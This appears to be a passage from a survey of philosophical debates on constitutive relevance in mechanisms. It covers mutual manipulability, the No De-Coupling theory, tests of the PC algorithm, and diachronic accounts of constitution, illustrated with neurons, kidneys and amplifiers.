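They compare two models of the mimosa. In both, various interventions cause the folding and, separately, cause changes in the cells. One model adds that the changes in the cells constitute the folding, while the other has only the common causes. The two models predict the same correlations under all of these interventions. If an experimenter touches the plant and finds that the leaves fold and the cells release potassium, she has no reason to prefer the model with constitution. The same holds if she blocks the potassium channels with a drug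 and the leaves stay open, because the drug also counts as a common cause of the change in the cells and the change in the plant's behaviour.

In the blog discussion, Krickel describes a different difficulty with Woodward's amendment. The exemption covers only variables on which ψ supervenes. To know that an experiment qualifies, we must already know that the exempted part helps to make up ψ, which is what we wanted to learn from the experiment. Adding time to the definition of causation does not remove this circularity, because it changes what counts as a cause, not which variables are exempt.

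Baumgartner and Gebharter's own solution is to add a *fat-handedness criterion* to MM. By supervenience, nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, so the criterion requires every intervention on ψ, in Woodward's amended sense, to be a common cause of ψ and at least one φ in the proposed set of constituents. The evidence that a set meets this criterion is that experimenters fail to find an intervention on ψ that changes none of its φs. On this account, a set of activities is constitutively relevant to ψ if and only if it satisfies both MM and the fat-handedness criterion.

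Suppose botanists keep discovering causes of the mimosa's folding, and each cause also changes something in the cells of the joints. The model with only common causes does not explain this pattern. If the cells and the folding were merely correlated, we would expect someone eventually to find a cause of the folding that left the cells unchanged. The model with constitution explains why nobody does. The support for constitution is indirect because it comes from an inference to the best explanation of many experiments, and the discovery of a single cause that changed the folding but not the cells could overturn it. Baumgartner and Casini later developed this idea into the No De-Coupling theory (NDC).

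The criterion does not obviously solve the problem of the nervous person whose heart speeds up during word-stem completion. It applies to a set as a whole and requires only that each intervention change some member. If a set of neural activities meets the criterion, so does the same set with her heartbeat added, and her heartbeat already seemed to satisfy MM. Baumgartner and Gebharter do not claim that their account matches how scientists use the notion of constitutive relevance, and they say they have not begun the case studies that would show this.

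### One push or two paths

Piccinini's blog post criticizes a later version of the argument, by Baumgartner and Casini. He says that scientists manipulate wholes and parts all the time, so something must be wrong with an argument that implies this is impossible. But the critics deny only that these experiments are ideal interventions on ψ with respect to φ, and an experiment can succeed without being one.

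He also complains that the critics use Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention, when Craver gave his own for this purpose in 2007. Baumgartner answers in the comments that Craver's definition also makes the crucial requirement that the intervention not reach the second variable by a path that avoids the first. Krickel agrees, and doubts that Craver's remark in brackets about supervenience avoids the problem. The critics seem to be right on this point.

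Piccinini's more interesting objection is that the three causal structures leave out a fourth. Someone who pushes a cart full of groceries also pushes the groceries, because they are part of the loaded cart. There is one push, without separate paths to the cart and the groceries. He proposes a mixed path, with a causal link from the push to the loaded cart and a constitutive link from the loaded cart to the groceries.

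Baumgartner replies that causal models define paths by the variables on them. ψ and φ are different variables, so the paths from an intervention to each are different too. He thinks the cart example is irrelevant because the push moves the cart, which moves the groceries, in a single causal chain. The premise of non-causality rules out such a chain between a phenomenon and its constituents. He also asks what a mixed path is, and insists that under Woodward's theory the intervention causes both variables, whatever other links we add. Krickel thinks the number of paths matters little, since the critics' argument requires only that the intervention changes both variables without either causing the other.

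Piccinini answers that he means the cart including its groceries, so the link between the two is constitutive. But if we allow mixed paths and count an intervention as ideal when it reaches φ through ψ by a constitutive link, we would need to know that the link exists before we could call the intervention ideal. His proposal would make MM coherent but would be circular in the same way as Woodward's exemption.

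Baumgartner also asks Piccinini whether ψ is identical to its constituents, and grants that the problem goes away if it is. He may be conceding too much. Even if ψ is identical to all the organised activities of its parts together, it is not identical to ALML's firing, which is only one of them, so the parthood version of the argument would still apply to that neuron.

Other participants suggest that MM is about how to discover constitutive relevance, not what the relation is. Mark Couch had argued this in 2011, and Piccinini agrees with him. The distinction is useful, but it does not save the test as Craver stated it, because the test requires impossible interventions whether it is a method of discovery or a definition. In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (2025), Kistler still accepted the central objection that the requirements on interventions make mutual manipulability impossible.

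The post does make a more promising suggestion, which needs no ideal intervention on a whole. Piccinini describes top-down experiments as interventions on the *input* to the whole, which then affect the component of interest. Bottom-up experiments change a component, which affects the output through other components. In the worm, neither the touch (ψin) nor the backward movement (ψout) contains ALML's firing, so ordinary causation can connect the firing to both. Craver, Glennan and Povich based their 2021 reply on a similar reinterpretation.

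## 2010 to 2025: Constitution as a non-causal dependence

Mechanists who accept that ideal interventions on wholes are impossible but still think constitution is non-causal need another way to define constitution. Some use regularities in which activities occur together with the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory (NDC) instead bases its definition on the same impossibility that made MM incoherent.

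### Regularities and redundant parts

Jens Harbecke in 2010 and Mark Couch in 2011 adapted an idea that the philosopher John Mackie had applied to causes. A short circuit cannot burn down a house by itself, but it can be a necessary part of a set of conditions, including oxygen and something flammable, that together are enough for a fire. On Harbecke's and Couch's regularity accounts, a constituent is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of activities that together suffice for the phenomenon. "Necessary" here means only that the rest of the set would not suffice without the constituent, though a different set might. Baumgartner and Gebharter treat both accounts as ways to make precise the requirement that a constituent not be redundant.

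The accounts work well for parts that can replace each other. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of dissolved particles in her blood. Write ψ for this regulation, φ₁ and φ₂ for the work of the left and right kidneys, and φ₃ for a hormonal signal that both kidneys need:

- φ₁ and φ₃ together suffice for ψ, but neither does alone.
- φ₂ and φ₃ together suffice for ψ, but neither does alone.
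- All three together suffice, but they would still suffice without φ₁ or without φ₂.

The left kidney's work is necessary within the first set and the right kidney's within the second. A constituent has to be necessary within only one set, so both are constituents, even though neither is necessary within the third. By contrast, MM's bottom-up test might not detect one kidney's contribution, because removing that kidney could leave ψ unchanged.

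Regularities are less useful for separating a part's work from its side effects. Suppose the left kidney warms slightly when, and only when, it works. Then ψ also occurs whenever the warmth and the hormonal signal occur together, and the warmth is a necessary part of that pair. To tell the warmth from the work, someone would have to break the pattern, for example by warming a kidney that has stopped.

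In 2015 Harbecke proposed an experimental method based on John Stuart Mill's method of difference. An experimenter compares two situations that match in all unmeasured constituents, and changes a part in only one of them. If the phenomenon changes only there, she concludes that the part is a constituent. Baumgartner and Casini object in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017) that even a perfect match would not justify this conclusion. Whatever changed the part and the phenomenon is a common cause of both, which would explain the result even if the part were not a constituent.

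### The four conditions of NDC

Baumgartner and Casini call a cause *surgical* if it changes ψ without changing any of the parts under study. MM failed because a whole cannot change without some change in its constituents, so surgical causes are impossible when the parts under study include all the constituents. NDC uses this impossibility as its criterion for constitution. A phenomenon's constituents are a set of parts such that any cause that changes the phenomenon must also change at least one of them.

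Baumgartner and Casini restated the theory in 2025, in a paper that mainly attacks the rival view of constitution as causal betweenness. An activity φ₁ is constitutively relevant to ψ if and only if there is a collection of variables V, containing ψ and a set of activities that includes φ₁, for which four conditions hold:

1. *Parthood.* Whenever the activities in the set occur, they are together a spatiotemporal part of an occurrence of ψ.
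2. *Coupling.* Any variable in V that causes ψ also causes, by a separate route, one or more of the activities in the set.
3. *Minimality.* If we remove any one activity from the set, the rest no longer satisfy coupling.
4. *No de-coupling.* Coupling continues to hold however we expand V.

The 2017 version has the same content but includes minimality under coupling.

Minimality solves a problem with the earlier fat-handedness criterion. A set of neural activities that meets that criterion would still meet it if we added a nervous person's heartbeat. Under NDC, the heartbeat does not belong in the set, because the neural activities are coupled with the task without it. Baumgartner and Casini give the example of a car whose engine also runs the air conditioning. Starting the engine changes both the air conditioning and the car's movement, but a set that already contains the engine doesn't need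 the air conditioning.

The fourth condition excludes coincidences. Suppose a laboratory has made worms reverse only by tapping their dish, which also jolts the gut. The jolting is coupled with the reversal among the causes this laboratory has studied. If the experimenters then make a worm reverse by shining light on its ALM neurons, which does not jolt the gut, the coupling fails.

NDC also counts both kidneys as constituents, since each belongs to some set that meets the conditions, though perhaps not to the same one. Baumgartner and Casini argue that this reference to sets does not make constitution depend on which variables a scientist happens to study, because φ₁ need only belong to some suitable set, and the coupling has to survive every addition to V.

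### Sodium and potassium currents

The current across a nerve cell's membrane gives a simple example. Sodium ions flow into the cell through one kind of channel, and potassium ions flow out through another. Let ψ be the total current across a piece of membrane, φ₁ the sodium current and φ₂ the potassium current.

We need two simplifications. The first is to ignore the leak current, a small flow of ions through other channels. The second is to suppose that an electronic device holds the voltage across the membrane fixed. Otherwise, blocking the potassium channels would change the voltage, which would change how many sodium channels open. With these simplifications:

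ψ = φ₁ + φ₂

If inward current is counted as negative, a sodium current of −3 units and a simultaneous potassium current of +1 give a total of −2. A drug that blocks half of the potassium current reduces it to +0.5 and changes the total to −2.5, but leaves the sodium current at −3. The drug is therefore a surgical cause of the total with respect to the sodium current, so the sodium current alone does not satisfy coupling. The potassium current alone does not satisfy it either, because a drug that blocks sodium channels changes the total without changing the potassium current.

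But no drug can change the total current without changing at least one of the two currents. The pair therefore satisfies coupling, and it is minimal because neither current satisfies coupling alone. Both are parts of what happens at the membrane, so under NDC both are constituents of the total current.

The dependence is asymmetric, because a cause can change the constituents without changing the phenomenon. For example, if some cause changed the sodium current to −2.5 and the potassium current to +0.5, the total would stay at −2. Baumgartner and Casini regard such causes as uninformative about constitution, since they don't change ψ.

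Suppose we now include the leak current. A drug that acts only on the leak channels changes the total current but not the sodium or potassium current, so those two no longer satisfy coupling as a set, and we have to add the leak current. The sodium and potassium currents may still be relevant, because both belong to the new set of three. In general, one surgical cause is enough to reject a set without showing that any particular member is irrelevant.

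The example is easier than most cases in biology because its equation rules out a surgical cause. A botanist who studies the mimosa has no such equation for the folding of its leaves, so she has to keep looking for causes that change the folding without changing any of the activities in her proposed set.

### Why the authors call the relation non-causal

Baumgartner and Casini give two reasons to think that NDC describes a non-causal relation. One is that the constituents are parts of the phenomenon, and most philosophers think that causes and effects cannot overlap. Baumgartner and Casini admit that this reason is not conclusive, since few theories of causation explicitly rule out overlap and Leuridan accepts causation between wholes and parts.

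The other reason is the form of the definition. We can show that one variable causes another by finding a single possible intervention on the first that changes the second, but to show that it doesn't, we have to establish that no such intervention exists. NDC likewise requires that no surgical cause of the phenomenon exists, so in this respect constitution is more like causal irrelevance than causation. Baumgartner and Casini add that constitution is a special case of causal irrelevance, in which two things depend on each other although neither causes the other.

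The second argument is weaker than the first. A claim can deny that something exists and still be about causation. For example, "the virus is the only cause of the fever" means that the fever has no other cause, but being the only cause is a causal relation. The case for a non-causal relation therefore seems to depend mainly on parthood.

### An inference to the best explanation

Baumgartner and Casini call their theory *abductive*, meaning that we infer constitution as the best explanation of the evidence. They contrast this with research into causes, where an experimenter could in principle hold every other cause of Y fixed, change X, and see whether Y changes. Under ideal conditions, this one experiment would settle whether X causes Y. No such experiment is possible for constitution, even in principle, because any intervention that changes the phenomenon also changes some of its constituents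 by another route, which confounds the result.

As with the mimosa, a model with only common causes therefore always fits the data as well as a model with constitution. If no one ever finds a surgical cause, Baumgartner and Casini prefer the model with constitution because it explains this failure, but they acknowledge that the evidence does not rule out the other model.

Constitution, as NDC defines it, may not be able to explain the failure to find a surgical cause. If a constituent is simply a member of a minimal set of parts that no cause can separate from the phenomenon, then saying that no cause can separate them because they are constituents is nearly circular. In the membrane, the failure occurs because the total is the sum of the currents. The theory could avoid the circle by treating inseparability as a sign of some deeper dependence, such as supervenience, but its four conditions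 would then be a test for constitution rather than a definition of it.

### Searching for constituents with an algorithm

In 2017 Alexander Gebharter proposed that scientists could find constituents with the PC algorithm, which was designed to find causes. Casini and Baumgartner describe and argue against his proposal in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* (2023). The algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses measurements of several variables to infer which of them depend directly on which. It starts by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent given certain others, and infers the direction of the remaining links where possible.

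Gebharter argued that a complete set of constituents behaves statistically like a set of direct causes that fully determine their effect. A scientist could therefore run the PC algorithm on wholes and parts together, then use what she knows about which things are parts of which to decide whether each link is causal or constitutive.

PC assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only where the true structure of dependence makes them so. This assumption often fails when some variables completely determine others. For example, if A determines B and B determines C, knowing A is enough to know C, so B appears irrelevant to C even though it is C's direct cause. Gebharter tried to avoid such chains by limiting the data to two levels, a whole and its immediate parts.

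Casini and Baumgartner show that even two levels can be too many for PC. Their main example is an amplifier with two transistors in series. Given an input of 2 volts, the first transistor doubles it, a gain of 2 volts, and the second multiplies the resulting 4 volts by four, a gain of 12. The total gain is 14 volts. Once we know both individual gains, we know the total, and the input gives no further information about it. PC therefore removes the link between the input and the total gain.

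Gebharter could accept this, because he holds that higher-level properties have no causes or effects that would show up in data. But we can also work out the first transistor's gain by subtracting the second's from the total. Once PC conditions on the total gain and the second transistor's gain, it removes the link between the input and the first transistor, even though the input affects that transistor. The membrane currents would cause the same problem, since the total current minus the potassium current gives the sodium current.

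The problem can remain even when the parts cannot be inferred from the whole. Suppose people vote by raising either hand or both. If we know that someone voted, knowing which hand she raised does not help us predict the result, so PC removes the links between her hands and the result. But if we know what both hands did, we know whether she voted, so PC also removes the link between her vote and the result. The graph then does not connect the result to anything that produced it.

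Casini and Baumgartner also tested PC on 2,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 observations each. The data came from a structure like the amplifier's, with extra variables that made PC's task easier. In half of the data sets the transistors' gains completely determined the total, and in the other half the total also had some random variation of its own. With a standard statistical test, an average of 25.0 per cent of the links PC found were false when the gains completely determined the total, compared with 8.2 per cent when they did not. When they did, PC found the correct arrow from the first transistor to the total in 76.4 per cent of trials, but the one from the second transistor in only 13.5 per cent.

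Part of this difference comes from the statistical test, which fails when one variable determines another. Casini and Baumgartner repeated the experiment using a test without this flaw. In the repeat, false links made up 26.8 per cent with a fully determined total and 20.3 per cent without one, so most of these errors had little to do with constitution.

The results are good evidence against using PC in this way, but weaker evidence that constitution is not a kind of causation. As Casini and Baumgartner say, PC is also unreliable for *causes* that completely determine their effects.

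Glymour, Ramsey and Wang (2023), in *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*, reply with conditions under which PC does find constituents in the kind of data Gebharter had in mind. They also describe two fields in which they say PC has found constitution from data organised differently. Both sides could be right, since failures with amplifiers and votes don't rule out success elsewhere. But a scientist also needs to know in advance whether PC will work in her case. Casini and Baumgartner argue that she could not simply restrict PC to wholes that combine their parts in a suitable way, because she would have to know which parts are constituents before she could know how they combine.

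### How many causes are enough?

NDC does not provide a quick method either, because no finite number of experiments can show that a surgical cause will never turn up. Baumgartner and Casini accept this and say that no general rule determines when a scientist has tried enough causes, since that depends on the mechanism and on how much she already knows about it. They recommend varying both the interventions and the conditions as much as possible. Showing that a part is *not* a constituent also takes induction, because a part that fails in one set might belong to another that nobody has tried.

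This may be a realistic description of science. Şerban and Holm argue that NDC fits experiments on memory and long-term potentiation better than MM does. The long dispute over NMDA receptors also seems to fit, since neuroscientists kept testing the receptors' connection to spatial memory decades after the first knockout mice. But if every verdict is provisional, NDC clearly defines a mechanism's boundary without giving scientists a conclusive way to locate it.

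Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, propose a test that could work with a single experiment. An intervention that changes a whole also has to change some part, but it might directly target only one variable on each level. They call such an intervention *horizontally surgical* if the variables it targets on the different levels also change at the same time. In the simplified membrane, the potassium-channel blocker qualifies, because it targets only the total current on the upper level and only the potassium current on the lower one. The argument from this experiment to constitution has three premises:

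1. Any change in a phenomenon necessarily comes with a simultaneous change in at least one of its constituents on each lower level.
2. The drug changed the total current.
3. The only simultaneous change on the level below was in the potassium current.

It follows that the potassium current is a constituent of the total.

This seems to conflict with Baumgartner and Casini's 2017 claim that no single experiment can establish constitution. The two differ because the first premise here already rules out a model with only common causes. If we accept that every change in a phenomenon requires a change in a constituent, we only have to find out which part changed. The third premise is also hard to meet, because an experimenter needs a fairly complete list of what is on the lower level to know that nothing else there changed. A drug that also affected the leak current could mislead her.

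Many ordinary experiments would not qualify. A touch on the worm's head can activate several touch neurons, so it doesn't target a single part. Light on ALML alone might target a single part, but ALML fires before the worm starts to move, so the two changes are not simultaneous if ψ is the movement. The test works best for parts that contribute at the moment the whole changes, and less well for the early steps of a longer process. Baumgartner and colleagues present the test as a sufficient condition for constitution and leave open whether it could become a full definition.

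### What counts as a part, and what counts as ψ

NDC uses a thin notion of parthood, on which one thing is part of another if the region of space and time it occupies lies inside the other's. On this notion, the bacteria inside an aphid are as much parts of it as its own cells are. Baumgartner and Casini reply that mechanists generally take judgements about parthood for granted, as Craver did in 2007. This is a fair reply to Craver, but it means that minimality has to exclude almost everything inside a system that doesn't contribute to what the system does.

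Minimality may exclude too much. Baumgartner and Casini count a car's engine, transmission and wheels as constituents of its cruising. Suppose ψ is the car's speed. Pressing the accelerator changes the speed through the engine, but it also changes how fast the wheels turn, and so does braking. As long as the tyres grip the road, every cause of the car's speed changes how fast the wheels turn. The wheels alone therefore satisfy coupling, so minimality excludes the engine as redundant, just as it excludes the air conditioning.

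The engine cannot easily qualify by belonging to a different set. The set must contain something that turns with the wheels, because otherwise pushing the car while it is out of gear would change its speed without changing anything in the set. But a set that contains such a part doesn't need the engine.

The result changes if ψ is whether the car is moving *under its own power*. Suppose the driver switches off the engine just as a tow truck takes over at the same speed. This changes ψ and the engine, but the wheels turn as before, so the wheels alone no longer satisfy coupling and the engine can now be a constituent. Whether the engine belongs to the mechanism depends on which variable we use to represent what the car is doing.

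Baumgartner and colleagues assume that scientists do not use *gerrymandered* variables, meaning contrived ones such as "the worm reverses or it is Tuesday". They admit that mechanists have no explicit criterion for identifying them. The assumption doesn't help here anyway, because a car's speed and its moving under its own power are both ordinary things to study.

Defenders of NDC could reply that these are two phenomena, and that two phenomena can have different mechanisms. This is plausible for the car, but it makes NDC less useful for the worm. If ψ is only the backward movement, every cause of ψ changes the contraction of the muscles, so ALML is redundant. ALML's firing may not even be part of ψ, since it happens before the movement begins. ALML counts as a constituent only if ψ includes the earlier stages of the process and differs according to how the movement came about. Biologists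 then have to decide how much of the route from touch to movement belongs to the phenomenon before they can use NDC to identify which neurons are constituents.

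## 2014 to 2021: Parts as stages of a process over time

NDC uses a single variable, ψ, for an entire process, so it doesn't separate earlier stages from later ones. From 2014, several philosophers divided the process into stages, so that a part's activity could follow one stage and precede another. To do this, they had to drop or weaken Craver's 2007 assumption that constitution relates a whole to its parts all at once.

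A relation is *synchronic* if it holds at a single moment, and *diachronic* if it holds between things at different times. Michelangelo's *David* and its marble are a standard example of a synchronic relation, because the marble makes up the statue at every moment the statue exists. Causes usually come before their effects, so the assumption that constitution is synchronic gave Craver a reason to deny that it is causation. If φ and ψ take their values at the same time, neither can be an earlier cause of the other.

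This works less well for behaviours than for statues. When ALML fires, the worm has not yet moved and most of its reversal is still to come, so the firing and the whole reversal are never present at the same time.

### An action potential from start to finish

The electrical pulse in Craver and colleagues' example is called an *action potential*, and it is simple enough to use for comparing the accounts. Suppose transmitter from other neurons reaches a neuron at time t₀. The neuron sends its signals along a long fibre called the axon. If enough transmitter arrives, the voltage across the membrane at the start of the axon crosses a threshold at t₁. Sodium channels open, sodium ions flow in and the voltage climbs, which opens more sodium channels. This *rising phase* lasts until the voltage peaks at t₂. The sodium channels then shut, potassium ions flow out through other channels, and the voltage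 has fallen again by t₃. Meanwhile, the pulse travels down the axon. When it reaches the far end at t₄, the neuron releases its own transmitter.

The action potential at the start of the axon thus runs from t₁ to t₃, and its rising phase from t₁ to t₂. By Lewis's principle, the rising phase can cause the peak and the fall but not the whole action potential.

### Between the input and the output

*Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (Harinen 2014) starts from Craver's remark that an experimenter intervenes on ψ by supplying the conditions under which the system regularly does ψ. On Harinen's reading, the experimenter changes the input, ψin, and the behaviour of the whole is a regular connection between ψin and the output, ψout. MM then concerns three variables, ψin, φ and ψout. A top-down experiment changes ψin and measures φ, and a bottom-up experiment changes φ and measures ψout.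 Piccinini later made much the same suggestion in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*.

In Harinen's example of a bicycle brake, ψin is the force on the lever, φ is the movement of the cable, and ψout is the pressure of the pads on the rim. Squeezing the lever moves the cable, and moving the cable presses the pads against the rim. A loose mudguard can stop the brake from working, but squeezing the lever doesn't loosen the mudguard, so the mudguard fails the top-down test. The speedometer fails the bottom-up test because switching it off doesn't affect the brake, even though its reading drops when the rider brakes.

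Harinen also applies the idea to a neuron that passes on a signal. Here ψin is the arrival of transmitter at t₀ and ψout is the release of transmitter at t₄. The rising phase comes between them, as does the opening of any sodium channel that contributes to it. To test a channel, an experimenter would vary the signals reaching the neuron and see whether the channel responds, then change the channel and measure what the neuron releases. Changing one channel among many may make no visible difference, so Harinen asks what would happen if the experimenter could hold the other channels fixed.

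The relations in both experiments are causal. Because ψin and ψout describe the whole neuron and φ describes a small part of it, Harinen accepts that causation runs both down and up between levels. He still treats the relation between the neuron's behaviour and the combined activities of *all* its components as non-causal.

Harinen can count the top-down experiment as an ideal intervention only by using Woodward's exemption for variables that supervene on others. The arrival of the signal supervenes on what happens at perhaps a thousand receptors, so nobody can change the arrival while holding all the receptors fixed. Woodward defends the exemption with an imaginary medical researcher who denies that a drug can cause recovery, because nobody can take the drug without taking in what it is made of. Other scientists would find this argument silly. When Baumgartner and Gebharter applied the exemption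 to a single variable ψ, it implied that a whole causes its own part. Harinen avoids this result because the arrival of transmitter at t₀ does not contain the opening of a channel after t₁.

The exemption doesn't help with the receptors. A receptor's binding of transmitter is part of the signal's arrival, so the arrival can't cause it, and the receptor fails the top-down test. Yet receptors seem just as much a part of neural signalling as sodium channels. We could include them by choosing an earlier input, such as the neighbouring neuron's release of transmitter, but then we would have the same problem with whatever makes up that release.

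Krickel objects that Harinen turns constitutive explanation into a special kind of etiological explanation, and the philosopher Naftali Weinberger has made a related criticism. Whether Harinen's causes cross levels is partly a matter of wording. Craver and colleagues, who later built their matched interlevel experiments (MIE) on a similar structure, hold that ψin and ψout lie outside the process, so they are neither above nor below its components. Craver and colleagues can therefore accept the same causal relations without calling any of them interlevel.

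Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, also looks for components on the causal chain between a mechanism's input and output, but she denies that this implies causation between levels. She wants to keep three of Craver's claims: that interlevel experiments establish constitutive relevance, that these experiments are interventions, and that a mechanism and its components do not cause each other. Her account concerns the evidence that something is a component, which is a separate question from what makes it one. For example, experiments can show that a sodium channel's opening lies on the chain from the arriving transmitter to the released transmitter, and a neuroscientist can use this to identify the channel as a component.

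"Chain" is slightly misleading here, because many sodium channels open side by side during the rising phase. Prychitko mentions a similar exception, an amplifier whose transistors are all components even though they work in parallel. A better test would be whether a part lies on at least one causal path from input to output.

### Stages that affect parts

Krickel treats the phenomenon as a single process extended over time and divides it in two ways. A *spatial part* is what something smaller than the whole does during the process, such as a sodium channel opening during an action potential. A *temporal part* is what the whole does for some of that time, such as the rising phase of the action potential, which involves the same stretch of membrane for a shorter time.

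On her account, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if and only if:

1. X's φ-ing is a spatial part of S's ψ-ing.
2. Some temporal part of S's ψ-ing causes X's φ-ing.
3. X's φ-ing causes some temporal part of S's ψ-ing.

Suppose one sodium channel opens halfway through the rising phase. The rise up to that point causes the channel to open, and its opening contributes to the rest of the rise and to the peak. None of these stages contains the opening, so both causal relations are consistent with Lewis's principle. The channel's opening is therefore constitutively relevant to the action potential.

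The rising phase itself doesn't qualify, because it isn't a spatial part, but Craver and colleagues say that it partly constitutes the pulse. They seem to use "constitute" for the stages of a process as well as for the activities of its smaller parts.

Krickel holds that constitutive relevance is not a causal relation, even though the second and third conditions are causal. The channel's opening neither causes the whole action potential nor results from it. Similarly, a man can be your brother-in-law because he married your sister, without being married to you.

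One reason Krickel gives for dividing the phenomenon is that different components matter at different times. Sodium channels help to explain the pulse's rise, while potassium channels help to explain its fall. If we represent the whole pulse by one variable, we might learn that potassium channels are relevant to it but not which aspect of it they explain. Her account also requires less experimental evidence than NDC does, since one successful intervention in each direction is enough in principle.

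Krickel's definition applies to single occurrences, such as one mouse's search for the platform in a pool. Nobody can change a search that has already happened, so she suggests comparing searches that are otherwise alike. In one pair, the mouse's hippocampus behaves differently at a certain time, and the experimenter checks whether the mouse's later behaviour differs too. In another pair, the mouse enters the pool at a different place, and the experimenter checks whether the hippocampus later behaves differently.

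The experimenter also has to test several mice, because an individual may have unusual components. Krickel imagines a mouse whose weak stomach growls whenever the mouse moves quickly, and the growling affects how the mouse moves. The growling is constitutively relevant to this mouse's movement, but not to the movement of mice in general.

This example suggests that the nervous person who completes words is a problem for Krickel's account. If starting the task speeds up her heartbeat, and the faster heartbeat then slows her answers, her heartbeat satisfies all three conditions. Testing more people would not exclude it if the task makes most of them nervous. Krickel's account shows how the experiments can be coherent, but it probably still counts as components some bodily reactions that we would want to leave out.

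Krickel considers the further objection that no stage of the phenomenon comes early enough to cause the activity of its first component. She replies that we can divide the first stage into shorter ones. This works for a sodium channel that opens slightly after t₁, because part of the rise comes before the opening, but not for a channel that opens exactly when the action potential begins, however short the stages are. For that channel, as for Harinen's receptors, we would have to say that the phenomenon begins earlier.

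### Constitution as continuous causation

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021), in *Diachronic Constitution*, go further and defend a form of constitution that itself takes time and results from continuous causation in both directions. They accept that the marble constitutes *David* synchronically, but their claim concerns dynamical systems, in which both the small elements and the large-scale organisation change over time.

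Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's main example is a layer of fluid heated from below. If the temperature difference between the bottom and the top is small, the fluid as a whole stays still. Above a critical difference, it begins to turn over in parallel rolls, called *Bénard cells*. The rolls depend on how the molecules move and also constrain that movement. According to them, constitution in such a system just is this continuous, reciprocal causation between the small scale and the large.

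An action potential involves similar feedback. In the standard model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, the voltage V across a patch of membrane changes according to this equation, if we ignore current from neighbouring patches:

C dV/dt = −(I_Na + I_K + I_L)

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by one unit. I_Na, I_K and I_L are the sodium, potassium and leak currents, with inward current counted as negative. A strong inward sodium current raises V. The sodium current depends on how many sodium channels are open, and these channels respond to V after a short delay. During the rising phase, V and the inward sodium current therefore increase each other.

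If we extend Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's view to this case, the channels constitute the action potential through their exchange with the voltage, and this exchange takes the whole interval from t₁ to t₃. An experimenter can test for the exchange by holding the voltage fixed with a device. The channels can still open, but their opening no longer changes the voltage, so there is no action potential.

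Kirchhoff and Kiverstein argue that a process is never wholly present at one moment. This seems right, since at t₁ most of the action potential has yet to happen. They also argue that time is continuous, so any description of a system's state at an instant is an average over a short period. This second argument is less convincing, because continuous change is compatible with exact states at an instant. In Hodgkin and Huxley's model, V has a definite value and rate of change at every instant, just as a moving car has a speed at every instant even though it needs time to cover any distance.

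Feedback also doesn't require a whole to act on its own parts. Craver and colleagues say we should understand causal cycles as sequences in time. The voltage at one moment affects the channels slightly later, which then affect the voltage later still. The complete pulse is neither cause nor effect in any of these steps.

*Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* applies diachronic constitution outside neuroscience, to the *extended mind*, the thesis that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can be parts of someone's thinking. Critics object that the thesis's defenders mistake causes of thinking for parts of it. This objection is weaker if constitution can be a form of causation. But we would still have to say which things that interact with a person are parts of her mind and which, such as someone she is talking to, are not.

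Leuridan and Lodewyckx (2020), in *Diachronic causal constitutive relations*, similarly argue that constitutive relations in biology and psychology are diachronic and causal. They build on earlier work by Kirchhoff and support their argument with two cases from scientific practice. They conclude that mechanists should give up the strict distinction between constitution and causation.

The doctoral thesis *Interlevel causation from an interventionist point of view* (2021) defends the same conclusion against three reasons for separating constitution from causation: causes and effects must be independent of each other, constitution is symmetric, and constitution is synchronic. The thesis argues that these reasons are much weaker once we recognise that the processes in question take time. It defines constitutive relevance as a causal relation that runs in both directions. It also argues that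 other accounts mostly add causal relations between levels when they should treat constitutive relevance itself as causal.

For the action potential, this could mean that the rising phase causes *later parts* of the pulse. That is true, but Krickel and Craver would agree. It could also mean that the rising phase causes the entire pulse from t₁ to t₃, which Lewis's principle rules out. Adding a delay doesn't help, because the pulse begins at the same moment as its rising phase. The complete pulse can't cause its rising phase either, because the rising phase ends before most of the pulse's other stages happen.

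### A timeless relation to a process

Philosophers who think that constitution is non-causal can accept that processes take time. March is part of the year, even though the whole year is never present in March, and it makes no sense to ask how long March takes to become part of the year. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein quote a similar remark by the philosopher Karen Bennett, who says that the time slices of a persisting object compose it "simpliciter", meaning without qualification and so not *at* any particular time. In the same way, the rising phase can be part of the action potential even though the entire pulse never exists at any one moment.

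Calling constitution "synchronic" hides this possibility. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein are right that a process and its stages, unlike a statue and its marble, are not all present at once, but it doesn't follow that the stages *cause* the process they make up. Craver and colleagues criticise the usual diagram of a mechanism, which Craver himself used in 2007, for combining an entity's synchronous relations to its parts with a process's temporal relations to its stages.

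Whether a rise in voltage is part of an action potential may still depend on later events. If someone stopped the voltage from climbing further just after t₁, no action potential would occur, so the rise would not be the rising phase of one. This isn't backward causation. Similarly, the first goal in a football match is the winning goal if nobody scores afterwards, but the rest of the match does not cause that goal.

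Much of the disagreement then depends on what we take ψ to be:

| What ψ refers to | When it happens | Is the rising phase part of it? | Does the rising phase cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the complete pulse | t₁ to t₃ | yes | no |
| the peak | t₂ | no | yes |
| the fall in voltage | t₂ to t₃ | no | yes |
| the release of transmitter | t₄ | no | yes |

Someone who thinks that constitution is causal could dispute the "no" in the first row and accept the rest. No experiment on the neuron would settle this, because both sides expect the same results. If an experimenter blocks enough sodium channels before t₁, for example, both expect no action potential and no release at t₄. They disagree about whether a cause can overlap with its effect. Giving up Lewis's principle would not change what we should expect to observe, and it would raise the problem of how a stage could help cause itself, so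 it seems better to keep the principle.

How we describe ψ affects which parts count as components. If ψ is the action potential from t₁ to t₃, the binding of transmitter to receptors is an earlier cause of ψ. If ψ is the whole process of passing on a signal, starting with the arrival of transmitter, the binding happens within ψ and can be part of its mechanism. Biologists can study either phenomenon, so those who list different components may not disagree about the neuron.

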